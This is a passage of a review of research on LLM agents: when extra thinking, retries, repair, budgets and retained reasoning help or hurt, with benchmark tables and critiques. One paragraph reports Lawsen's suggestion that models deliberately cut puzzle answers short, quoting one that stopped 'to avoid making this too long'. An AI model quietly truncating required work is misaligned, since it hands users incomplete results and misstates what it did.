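The table also leaves out actions that can't be undone. If one of the 20 actions sends an email to the wrong customer, the harm outweighs the fraction of a cent saved by not thinking longer first. Fresh attempts also require a way to reset the environment, which is easy with a puzzle but usually impossible with a real inbox.

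### Checking again on websites

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks from WebArena, a collection of working websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent could take up to 30 steps per task, although most tasks need only about six. It solved 14.8% of the tasks when it acted without thinking and 23.8% when it thought before each action.

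The researchers then spent extra tokens in three ways:

- Checking again. When the agent announced that it had finished, a prompt asked it to reconsider, and it could go back to acting.
- Forced thinking. Before each action, a prompt told the agent to wait and think again, up to four times.
- Voting. The agent proposed three, five or seven actions at each step and took the most common one.

Checking again raised success to at least 28%. Forced thinking levelled off near 26%, and voting helped least although it used the most tokens. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time after a check, compared with 15% after forced thinking, which mostly led it to reorder its subtasks. According to the researchers, checking helped more because only a further step can reveal something new about the website.

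The evidence for this explanation is thin. With 62 tasks, each task counts for 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between checking and forced thinking is about one task, and the gain over the original agent is about three. The prompts also came at different moments. The check came only when the agent was about to stop, so some of its benefit may have come from keeping the agent from stopping too early. A prompt to think harder at that same moment might have done as well. With more checks, success eventually fell as the agent began replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

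Making newer models think more has also had mixed results. Sun and colleagues made two 2026 models extend their thoughts before acting. On SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote more than twice as much and went from solving 48.7% of the bugs to 49.3%, while Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 52.0% to 48.7%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek stayed at 50.6% and Qwen rose from 39.3% to 46.1%. None of these differences in success was statistically significant. Both models already thought before every action, so the results show only the effect of extra thinking. Thinking at all can still matter a great deal, as it did for Gemma.

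### Training with a growing limit

A prompt at the end of an attempt can't teach an agent when to explore and when to stop. The researchers behind *Thinking vs. Doing* therefore developed a training method called TTI, for Test-Time Interaction. In each round the agent attempts many tasks, and training makes it imitate its own successful attempts. The limit on the number of steps in round $i$ is

$$h_i = \min(10\,i,\ 30),$$

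so the agent gets 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from then on. On the 62 WebArena tasks, this schedule reached 32.3%, compared with 29.5% for one that added a single step per round.

For the full benchmarks, language models generated the training tasks and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on WebVoyager (427 tasks on real websites) and on all 812 WebArena tasks.

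| Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Trained with a fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Trained with TTI | 64.8 | 26.1 |

Training the agent with a 30-step limit from the start made it worse on WebVoyager than it had been before, because it began exploring aimlessly. With TTI, its attempts first became shorter, then longer. As they lengthened, the agent returned to earlier pages and ran new searches more often, and thought less at each step.

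In one task, the trained agent had to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. The first recipe it opened was blocked by a pop-up and the second gave no temperature, so it returned to the list and found a third. Early in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe. But success on GitHub tasks fell from 54.8% to 45.2%, partly because the agent looked elsewhere on the web when it could have used the site's own filters. In another case, it submitted a software project even though it had written that the project dated from 2021 and the task required one from 2022. More steps would not have helped, because it already had the fact it needed.

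TTI lengthens interaction during training, whereas Shu and colleagues' WMAct shortens it. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. The baking temperature is on a page the agent hasn't opened, so an agent that learns to stop early will miss it, but a Sokoban board is fully visible. Wrong clicks are also usually easier to reverse than wrong pushes. The methods also prepare agents for different tests. TTI's agent can keep browsing, so a habit of going back helps it, but that habit doesn't help WMAct's agent when it has to solve a puzzle in a single turn.

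### When longer runs stop helping

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which more interaction stops improving results. Their benchmark combines 496 tasks in search, programming, reasoning and tool use, and the agent always has the tools for all of them. Whenever an agent tried to finish before its context had reached a set size, the researchers told it to continue.

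Success usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though sometimes it fell from the start. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved until its context held about 112,000 tokens. Neither asking agents to summarise their progress nor giving them advice from GPT-5 removed the plateau, although the advice raised scores, most clearly in programming.

This is a harsh test of interaction, because an agent that already has the right answer can only keep it or lose it. Agents failed with large budgets on tasks they had solved with small ones, but some of these failures were probably due to chance, because each budget required a new run from the start.

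Allowing four fresh attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one success by about half, but the agents often couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded. GPT-5 was generally worse at choosing among the attempts than the models were at judging their own. Newer judges still struggle. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a GPT-5.6 model scored 180 runs on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with both successful and failed runs, and the median gap between scores on the same task was only 0.049.

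### Dividing a fixed budget into more turns

Li and colleagues lengthened the whole run, so their agents used more tokens as they interacted more. In *MT-PINGEVAL*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) kept the token limit fixed and changed only the maximum number of turns. Two copies of a model play games in which each player has information that the other needs. In one game, one player describes a photograph and the other has to pick it out of six. Each player can write 128 tokens in total, divided equally over a conversation of up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns.

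In the two picture-guessing games, every model became less accurate with more turns. In principle, more turns shouldn't hurt, because the players could spread the same message over several turns and ignore each other in between. Real models also did worse than Zhai and colleagues' proof about extra turns implies.

Results in the other games were mixed. In a game where each player saw one of two images and the questions were about both, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16 when it could think privately, but rose from 53.2% to 59.3% when it couldn't. Thinking and conversation may therefore partly replace each other, although the comparison favours thinking because private thoughts didn't count towards the 128 tokens. Models also improved with more turns in a game about finding the record that two databases share, but mostly because they had more chances to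 guess. With 16 turns, a program that proposed random records beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

The models often ended the conversation too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 allowed turns on average in the photograph game. It therefore also wrote fewer tokens, so the token budgets were equal but the number of tokens used was not. Because the models used their turns badly, these results don't establish how much a better player could gain from them. People playing a similar game with 12 distracting images succeeded 86–91% of the time with about 60 words per conversation, though they had no word limit and were not given the option of answering that there was no match.

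The feedback in these games also comes from another language model, which may describe a picture vaguely or misunderstand a question. The result is therefore weaker evidence about agents in environments without this problem, such as Sokoban or code execution.

### Reviewing an answer without new information

An agent that reviews its work without observing anything new uses a second turn only to think. Early language models did this badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to criticise their own answers and try again, up to twice. In a second version, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the retries as soon as the model was right.

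| Percentage correct | First answer | After two reviews | Reviews that stop at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without feedback, the reviews made every score worse. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer. The setup with correctness feedback rules out the first kind of change, so the scores in the last column could not fall. The common-sense questions were also multiple choice, so learning that one option was wrong made the next guess easier.

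Huang and colleagues also tested having several copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses per maths problem, debate scored 83.0% and a majority vote scored 88.2%. Earlier work had credited debate with an improvement that came from generating more responses.

Those models had no training in long reasoning, and the claim in the title is now too strong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in reasoning models' chains of thought. Qwen3-4B explicitly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on school maths and 81.9% on the MATH500 problem set. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family rarely corrected the school-maths mistakes in writing, yet they gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that planted errors didn't affect models that thought before answering.

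A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to catch than planted ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests that a stronger model makes fewer shallow errors, and that the deep errors that remain are harder to correct by review. This would fit Li and Cai's finding that ordinary RL barely changed the share of errors an agent repaired. It could also explain why forced thinking did so little for Sun and colleagues' agents, since a model that already checks its work in the first thought has less to gain from being told to check again.

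Models can also try to produce the missing feedback themselves. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training a model to write a program, predict its output and use that prediction to revise the program. The training provides real outputs at first. In effect, the model learns to simulate running the code, so the feedback can only be as good as its predictions.

### Repairing a program or starting again

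Programming tasks often come with tests, so an agent can learn exactly how its program failed and use that to repair it. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that, even with this feedback, repair was not always better than drawing the same number of fresh samples, especially when the budget was small.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of feedback from that of having another try. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models each attempted 378 short Python problems. After a failure, the model got up to eight more tries, and Verma varied what it saw. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the end.

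| What the model sees when it retries | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original problem | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the error first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program, and the 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Showing models the test output gave no measurable benefit over telling them only that the program had failed. Verma attributes the harm from seeing the failed program to anchoring. Models that saw it wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started over. The penalty was largest for models whose first programs were usually poor, which is consistent with the harm coming from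 building on a bad start. Repair with test output appeared to help the smallest model by 12.2 points when compared with no retries, so the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline.

Even the models that started again depended on feedback from the environment, because the test results determined when they stopped. The experiment therefore shows that small models benefited from the pass-or-fail result but not from the details of the feedback.

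In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested larger models and reached a more favourable conclusion about repair. Each model had either one attempt and up to four repairs, or five independent attempts, at each of 164 short problems.

| Model | Solved with repairs | Tokens | Solved with fresh attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
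| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Repair matched or beat fresh attempts for all but the smallest model. But the differences were at most six problems, and the fresh attempts used more random sampling than the repairs.

The saving in tokens is also doubtful. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method drew five samples for every problem, including the many that a first attempt solves. At roughly 280 tokens per sample, sampling with the 70-billion-parameter Llama would have used about 70,000 to 80,000 tokens if it had also stopped at the first success, fewer than repair used. In Verma's experiment, where every method stopped at the first success, starting again used the fewest tokens for all three models.

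The content of the feedback seemed to matter in Arimbur's experiment. Models repaired about 77% of errors in which the message named an undefined variable or function, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave the wrong result. Feedback also helped more when combined with thinking. With two rounds of repair, the 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 12.2 points when asked to reason about the cause of an error before fixing it, compared with 6.7 points without that request, although results varied noticeably between runs.

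All these problems involve single functions that take a few hundred tokens to write. An agent working on a large program would have to redo far more if it started again, and a small edit may take far fewer tokens. Verma's models and those in Arimbur's comparison also didn't use long chains of thought, so the results may not apply to current agents.

### Teaching agents to keep to a budget

Comparisons at equal budgets usually impose the budget from outside. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to manage it themselves. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where the agent acts by writing code that calls apps. Before each turn, the prompt gave the total and remaining budget, measured in steps, generated tokens or app calls.

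Stating the budget was not enough to make an untrained model work within it. With a limit of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was set in tokens, the larger model exceeded it more than half the time. RL that rewarded only success helped, but agents still often ignored the budget.

The researchers compared ten rewards that accounted for the budget. One of the simplest gave 1 for success within the budget and 0 for everything else, and on average it came within 3.3 percentage points of whichever reward worked best at each budget. Cutting attempts off at the limit during training left a gap of 7.6 points, because it removed the examples of going over budget that the model could have learned from. BudgetMix also cuts attempts off at the limit, so it might do better if it let them finish and gave no reward to those that went over.

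Agents trained with several of these rewards interacted less often when steps were scarce. They made about 1.9 app calls per turn with 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. With fewer steps, they were therefore more likely to commit to several actions before seeing any result, as a single-pass planner does. They also adjusted to budgets not used in training. Agents trained only for success made about one call per turn with either 10 or 32 steps.

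Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of budget. An agent with a step budget can think at any length without using up its budget, and an agent with a token budget can ignore how long its actions take, so neither has to trade off thinking tokens against waiting time.

### Thinking while the environment responds

Thinking and acting compete for time mainly because agents do one after the other. When an agent runs a program's tests, it usually waits for the result before it resumes thinking. Sun and colleagues' method, Second Thought, uses that wait for more thinking. As soon as the main thought ends, four more copies of the model start writing short notes. One checks the assumptions behind the current action, one recalls earlier instructions, one prepares for likely results and one suggests alternatives. When the observation arrives, the copies stop, and the agent receives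 the observation and any finished notes together.

Sun and colleagues tested this with three models on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and simulated banking conversations. The average number of turns fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate rose significantly for two models, from 39.3% to 51.7% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 49.4% to 59.6% for MiniMax-M3. It didn't change significantly in the other seven combinations.

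In a controlled repeat of 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSeek, the notes cut the median time per task from 257 to 229 seconds. But they raised the price per task on SWE-Bench Pro by 66–182% across the three models, mostly because every copy had to read the whole context. With one copy instead of four, the increase was 16–36%.

The notes also worked better than an equal or larger amount of forced thinking in all four cases where Sun and colleagues could compare them. But only the copies received prompts to check assumptions or prepare for particular results, so the comparison doesn't control for instructions.

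In a further test on SWE-Bench Pro, the agent waited for all four copies to finish. Its success rate rose to 56.7%, compared with 52.0% for the normal version of the method and 49.3% for forced thinking. The average attempt took 44 turns, compared with 56 for the original agent. The main agent and its copies together wrote about 48,000 tokens, fewer than the 54,000 written under forced thinking. The content of the agent's thinking seems to have mattered more than the amount, and better-directed thinking replaced some of its actions.

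## Ablations: adding, keeping and deleting reasoning between actions

An agent's chain of thought may stay useful after the action it led to, if the model can still read it. Whether it can depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, executes its actions and controls what stays in its context. Researchers measure the effect of reasoning with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system and compare the results. Some ablations delete the agent's earlier reasoning or keep it where it would normally be removed, while others force the agent to reason before every action.

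### Three arrangements

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* distinguishes three ways to combine reasoning with actions. An agent can do all its reasoning before the first action, in which case it can't reason about anything it observes later. It can reason afresh on every turn while the harness deletes its earlier reasoning. Or it can reason on every turn and keep its earlier chains of thought in the context, which is retained reasoning. With $o$ for observations, $T$ for thoughts and $A$ for actions, the model's context at the start of the third turn is:

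| Arrangement | Context at the start of turn 3 |
|---|---|
| All reasoning first | $o_1, T_1, A_1, o_2, A_2, o_3$ |
| Fresh reasoning each turn | $o_1, A_1, o_2, A_2, o_3$ |
| Retained reasoning | $o_1, T_1, A_1, o_2, T_2, A_2, o_3$ |

Deleting a thought leaves every observation in place. Thinking adds no new facts about the environment, so deletion mainly makes the model repeat work. This hardly matters in Sokoban, because the current board shows everything the agent needs to finish the puzzle. An agent that has read forty web pages and ruled out six candidates has much more reasoning to redo.

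Some things in a thought are harder to recover. An agent may have decided to go through an archive backwards from the latest year, and its actions so far may not reveal the plan. It may also have predicted what an action would do. If the harness deletes the prediction, the agent can't compare it with the result and may not notice that the result is surprising. Keeping thoughts could therefore help an agent correct its world model during a task, although none of the ablations below tests this.

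### Deleting the reasoning of MiniMax-M2

A week after releasing its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) reported that many developers were running it incorrectly. Their software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, often because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send it back to the model. To show the effect, MiniMax compared M2's scores with reasoning kept and deleted.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Retained | Deleted |
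|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Simulated customer service | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Search questions | 72.0 | 66.0 |

Keeping the reasoning gave higher scores on all five benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified the gap was 11 of 500 bugs, which could be due to chance, and MiniMax doesn't report the number of runs or how much their scores varied. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 23 points on τ²-Bench and 12.6 points on BrowseComp. Coding agents may lose less when their reasoning is deleted because their edits and test results stay in the context and show much of what they were thinking.

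MiniMax's technical report of May 2026 describes the same kind of ablation. It reports consistent gains from retaining reasoning, with "particularly large" gains in deep search and software engineering, but gives no scores. The 2025 figures also show a large gain in search, but their smallest gain is in software engineering. The pattern may have changed, since the technical report also covers later models in the series, but this can't be checked without scores.

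These results are hard to interpret mainly because MiniMax fine-tuned M2 on examples that kept its earlier thoughts in one continuous record with its actions and observations. When a harness deletes the thoughts, M2 gets input of a kind that rarely or never appeared in those examples, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. A fairer test would train a second model with its earlier reasoning deleted and then test each model in its own format.

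The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because MiniMax trained its models during RL in many harnesses, including some that rewrite the context heavily. M2 may therefore have had some practice working without its old thoughts. Either way, the ablation shows developers how to run M2, but it is weaker evidence that retaining reasoning is better in general. It gives no evidence about single-pass planning, since MiniMax didn't test putting all the reasoning first.

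MiniMax does not always keep everything either. In its 2026 tests on BrowseComp, the harness dropped all the model's replies and all the tool results whenever the context was more than 30% full, so that the search could continue. On very long tasks, it may be useful to ask which thoughts to keep and for how long. Retention might also matter more when the agent has to discover the rules as it goes, as in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. OpenAI has reported its own result on retained reasoning for those games.

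### Retained reasoning in conversation

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, found that retention could also make results worse. They gave agents goals to pursue in conversation with simulated people:

- In a social role-play, the agent pursued a private goal, and another model scored its success from 0 to 10.
- In emotional support, the agent comforted someone in distress, and a model trained for the purpose rated it from 0 to 4.
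- In persuasion, the agent tried to get someone to donate part of a $2 payment to charity.
- In bargaining, the agent tried to buy an item cheaply. Its margin was 1 if it paid its own target price and 0 if it paid the midpoint between its target and the seller's, or if there was no deal.

Chat software usually deletes a model's reasoning after each reply. Chen and colleagues compared this with keeping the reasoning, using Qwen3.8-Flash. They also tested a setup of their own that keeps the reasoning. In it, the agent speaks by calling a tool named "interact" and receives the other person's answer as the tool's result. The model then treats the conversation as one long task with many tool calls instead of a series of separate requests.

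| Qwen3.8-Flash | Social goal | Support | Donation | Bargaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 7.92 | 1.47 | $0.63 | 0.40 |
| Thinking, then deleted | 8.19 | 1.69 | $0.68 | 0.51 |
| Thinking, retained | 8.01 | 1.61 | $0.67 | 0.57 |
| Conversation through a tool | 8.66 | 1.90 | $0.76 | 0.73 |

Retaining reasoning in ordinary chat lowered the averages for emotional support, the social goal and the donation, and improved the average for bargaining. The changes in emotional support and bargaining are clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the other two are no larger than that variation.

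The tool-based version did best on all four measures. Retention can't explain its advantage over the chat version with retention, because both kept the earlier reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to pursue a goal over many steps, and that presenting a conversation in the same form brings out that ability. If so, their result and MiniMax's may both arise because a model uses its earlier reasoning well when it appears in the format the model was trained on. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the tool-based version with reasoning deleted, so it isn't clear whether retention helped.

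When the harness deleted earlier thoughts, the model tended to repeat phrases from them that it could no longer read, which suggests it was redoing the same work. Keeping the thoughts in chat reduced this repetition, but it shortened the reasoning in only two of the four settings and lengthened it in the other two. The tool-based version used 35–62% fewer reasoning tokens per decision than chat with retention. In bargaining, it averaged 984 reasoning tokens per conversation, compared with 2,339 for chat with deletion.

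With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the tool-based version also had the best averages, though it led in donations by only two cents. That model retains reasoning only when it uses tools, so the comparison changes both the format and whether reasoning is retained.

The agents also behaved differently when they used the tool. Qwen and DeepSeek both opened with lower offers when bargaining and ended up paying less. In three emotional-support scenarios, the agents drew out new information with a specific question in 13 of 18 conversations, compared with 2 of 18 in ordinary chat with thinking. The researchers chose those scenarios because the tool-based version had done especially well in them, so the difference is probably smaller elsewhere.

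### Compulsory thinking before every action

More reasoning between actions can also make an agent worse at dealing with people. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool called "think" and told them they must call it before every other action, including every reply to the user. They tested the agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and must follow the company's rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without and with the compulsory call.

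| Model | Shop (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.22 → 73.21 | 50.00 → 42.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.03 → 68.14 | 58.00 → 52.00 |
| GPT-4o | 64.04 → 57.89 | 44.00 → 42.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.83 → 37.43 | 58.00 → 20.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.04 → 66.35 | 54.17 → 58.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.00 → 53.91 | 34.00 → 18.00 |

Eleven of the twelve scores fell. Most of the changes are small, and GPT-5's 8-point drop on the airline tasks amounts to only four tasks, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. All six models also scored lower on a third benchmark, which simulates a phone assistant, though four of them by less than a point.

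At least one of the paper's figures for Gemini in the shop is wrong. The two scores differ by 30.40 points, but the table and text both give the drop as 37.00. The drop is very large either way.

GPT-5 reasons before it acts, with or without a "think" tool. Its result therefore shows the effect of forcing a second round of thinking, and doesn't suggest that GPT-5 would do better with no reasoning at all. Scores also fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no built-in reasoning.

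Li, Oh and colleagues also tested a milder form of thinking, in which the agent writes a thought before each action, as in ReAct. They describe a similar trend, but their results are mixed. Across seven models and the same two sets of tasks, seven scores rose, five fell and two stayed the same. GPT-5 improved slightly on both sets. The harm therefore seems to come mostly from the compulsory tool call rather than from thinking before acting.

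The researchers' explanation is that agents told users less after thinking. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the order contained other items and the shop could cancel only whole orders. The agent had access to this rule, but the customer could learn it only from the agent. The agent without the extra thinking warned the customer, who decided to keep the order. The agent that had to think first overlooked the rule in its thought and asked the customer to confirm the cancellation. The customer agreed, and the agent failed the task.

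To test the explanation more widely, they counted replies of at least 150 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.24 such replies per task without the compulsory call and 0.40 with it, and GPT-4o fell from 0.64 to 0.12. GPT-5 (3.09 to 3.04) and Gemini (0.42 to 0.34) barely changed, so shorter replies can't easily account for GPT-5's lost airline tasks or for Gemini's collapse, the largest of all.

They also had GPT-4.1 count the pieces of information agents gave users, and the count fell for nearly all models. A human expert who checked 20 of DeepSeek's conversations found a smaller decrease (from 47.1 to 37.8 pieces per conversation) than GPT-4.1 did (from 47.8 to 32.5).

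Telling agents to share as much information as possible raised five of six scores by 1.7 to 4 points and left one unchanged. This suggests that sharing more information helps customer-service agents a little. However, the researchers gave the instruction only to agents without the compulsory call, so the result doesn't show that sharing too little caused the damage or that the instruction would repair it.

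### An optional place to think

In March 2025, Anthropic reported the opposite effect from a very similar tool on the same benchmark. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reproduces the definition given to the model, under which the tool won't obtain new information or change the database but will "just append the thought to the log". The tool lets the agent reason after a tool result, and the thought stays in the record like any other action. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could decide when to use it.

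On the shop tasks, the tool raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On the airline tasks, it raised the rate from 37.0% to 57.0% when Anthropic also added a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests, but it helped much less without that prompt. The advantage persisted when the model had to succeed on every one of up to five attempts at a task.

The 20-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the comparison agent had neither the tool nor the examples, and the examples alone might have helped. In a cleaner test on SWE-bench, where only the tool differed, the average gain was 1.6%.

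Anthropic also compared the tool with extended thinking, the model's built-in reasoning, which at that time happened before Claude began its response and not between tool calls. This is the closest comparison in these studies between reasoning first and reasoning between actions, although Claude could still think again each time the customer wrote. On the airline tasks, extended thinking did about as well as the tool without the special prompt. On the shop tasks, it scored 77.0%, slightly below the 78.3% for no thinking and about 4 points below the tool. Reasoning about tool results may have helped on the shop tasks, but the 4-point difference is only about five tasks.

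Several differences could explain why Anthropic's agent improved while Li, Oh and colleagues' agents got worse. Claude could skip the tool when it had nothing to work out, but the other agents had to think even before a simple reply. Claude also had no other reasoning switched on, whereas GPT-5 did. This can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o also had no other reasoning and still lost 6 points on the shop tasks. The models and prompts also differed, and neither study tested the same model with the tool both optional and compulsory.

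Anthropic now recommends Claude's built-in reasoning over the separate tool in most cases. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude determines for each request whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer, and may skip it even when developers have left thinking on.

### How providers handle earlier reasoning

Providers commonly used to keep a model's reasoning during a series of tool calls and delete it when the user sent a new message. They have been moving towards keeping it longer.

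| Models | Between tool calls | After a new user message |
|---|---|---|
| Older Claude models | Kept | Deleted |
| Current Claude models | Kept | Kept, unless the developer clears it |
| OpenAI, earlier rule | Kept | Deleted |
| OpenAI models with persisted reasoning | Kept | Kept if the developer chooses a setting for it |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kept | Deleted in ordinary chat |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Kept | Optional |

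Claude began keeping old reasoning with Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic states that this has "no negative effect on model performance", but gives no measurements. Qwen scored lower in emotional support when it kept old reasoning, so the claim doesn't hold for every model.

OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 describes a conversation in which the model's reasoning disappears after each step. *Responses API Context Management*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes a rule that developers must send reasoning back during tool calls. Under the same rule, the model doesn't see reasoning from older turns even if developers send it. OpenAI's newer documentation describes an "all_turns" setting, which puts the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the context on models that support it.

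Retained reasoning takes up context, and developers usually pay for the model to reread it. An agent that works for 20 turns and writes 200 tokens of reasoning on each will have reread 38,000 tokens of its own reasoning by the end. At the DeepSeek prices that Sun and colleagues recorded in July 2026, this costs as much as writing about 380 new tokens, so retention saves money if it shortens the agent's reasoning by more than 19 tokens per turn. At the Qwen prices, which had no discount for rereading, it costs as much as writing about 6,300. Retention would then have to save more than 300 tokens per turn, but this agent writes only 200. Deleting a thought from the middle of the context can also raise the bill, because it can prevent the server from reusing its stored results for the text that follows.

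Providers also restrict what developers can do with retained reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI return it encrypted. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, reasoning from the newest Claude models remains usable only while everything before it stays the same. If a developer edits the instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message, the request may fail or the model may lose the reasoning that followed the change.

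Earlier reasoning can also be unavailable after a harness switches models partway through a task. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if the harness switches from Fable to Opus, Opus has the earlier actions and observations but not the reasoning, like M2 with its thoughts deleted. If the harness switches back and has kept the full record, Fable can read its old reasoning again.

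## Recorded traces: wasted reasoning and ignored feedback

Ablations measure how much reasoning changes the final score, but they don't show how the model used it. To find out, researchers read traces, the full records of what a model wrote, did and observed. A trace can show that an agent found the right answer and then abandoned it, or that it ran the same failing command ten times. A trace is much weaker evidence that too much thinking caused a failure.

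### Correct and incorrect solutions in one chain of thought

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles to locate mistakes inside single chains of thought. They chose puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The models had up to 64,000 tokens to work out the complete list of moves and got no feedback while doing so.

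The prompt required the models to write out the full list of moves for each possible solution they considered, so the researchers could extract these candidates from the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and check them in a simulator. With one to four disks, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored incorrect ones. With five to seven disks, correct solutions usually came after incorrect ones. With eight or more, the traces contained almost no correct solutions, and the model often fixed on an early wrong one.

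The clearest waste is continuing to reason after reaching a correct solution. On easy puzzles, versions of the models without extended thinking did as well or better with fewer tokens. But a model without outside feedback can't fully verify its solution, so some further checking is reasonable. If a simulator had confirmed the solution, the search would have ended.

Two other results are harder to explain as sensible caution. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to use fewer, although they were well below the token limit. They also failed at about the same number of disks in Tower of Hanoi even when they were given the algorithm.

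### The replies, and how later models fare

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the tests, partly because long solutions run into output limits. But by Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short deliberately, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". In the traces Shojaee and colleagues examined, the first wrong move in an eight-disk solution came at about move 40 of 255, which looks more like a mistake than an abbreviation.

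Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), $N$ pairs can cross in a boat for $k$ people only if $k \geq 4$ or $N \leq 2k - 1$. The Apple team had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, but a boat that size can take at most five pairs across. They later dropped those puzzles and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved and takes 11 moves.

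Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Writing the program is still single-pass reasoning, because the model receives no feedback. The result shows that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether models could carry it out by hand, which an agent that can run code wouldn't need to do.

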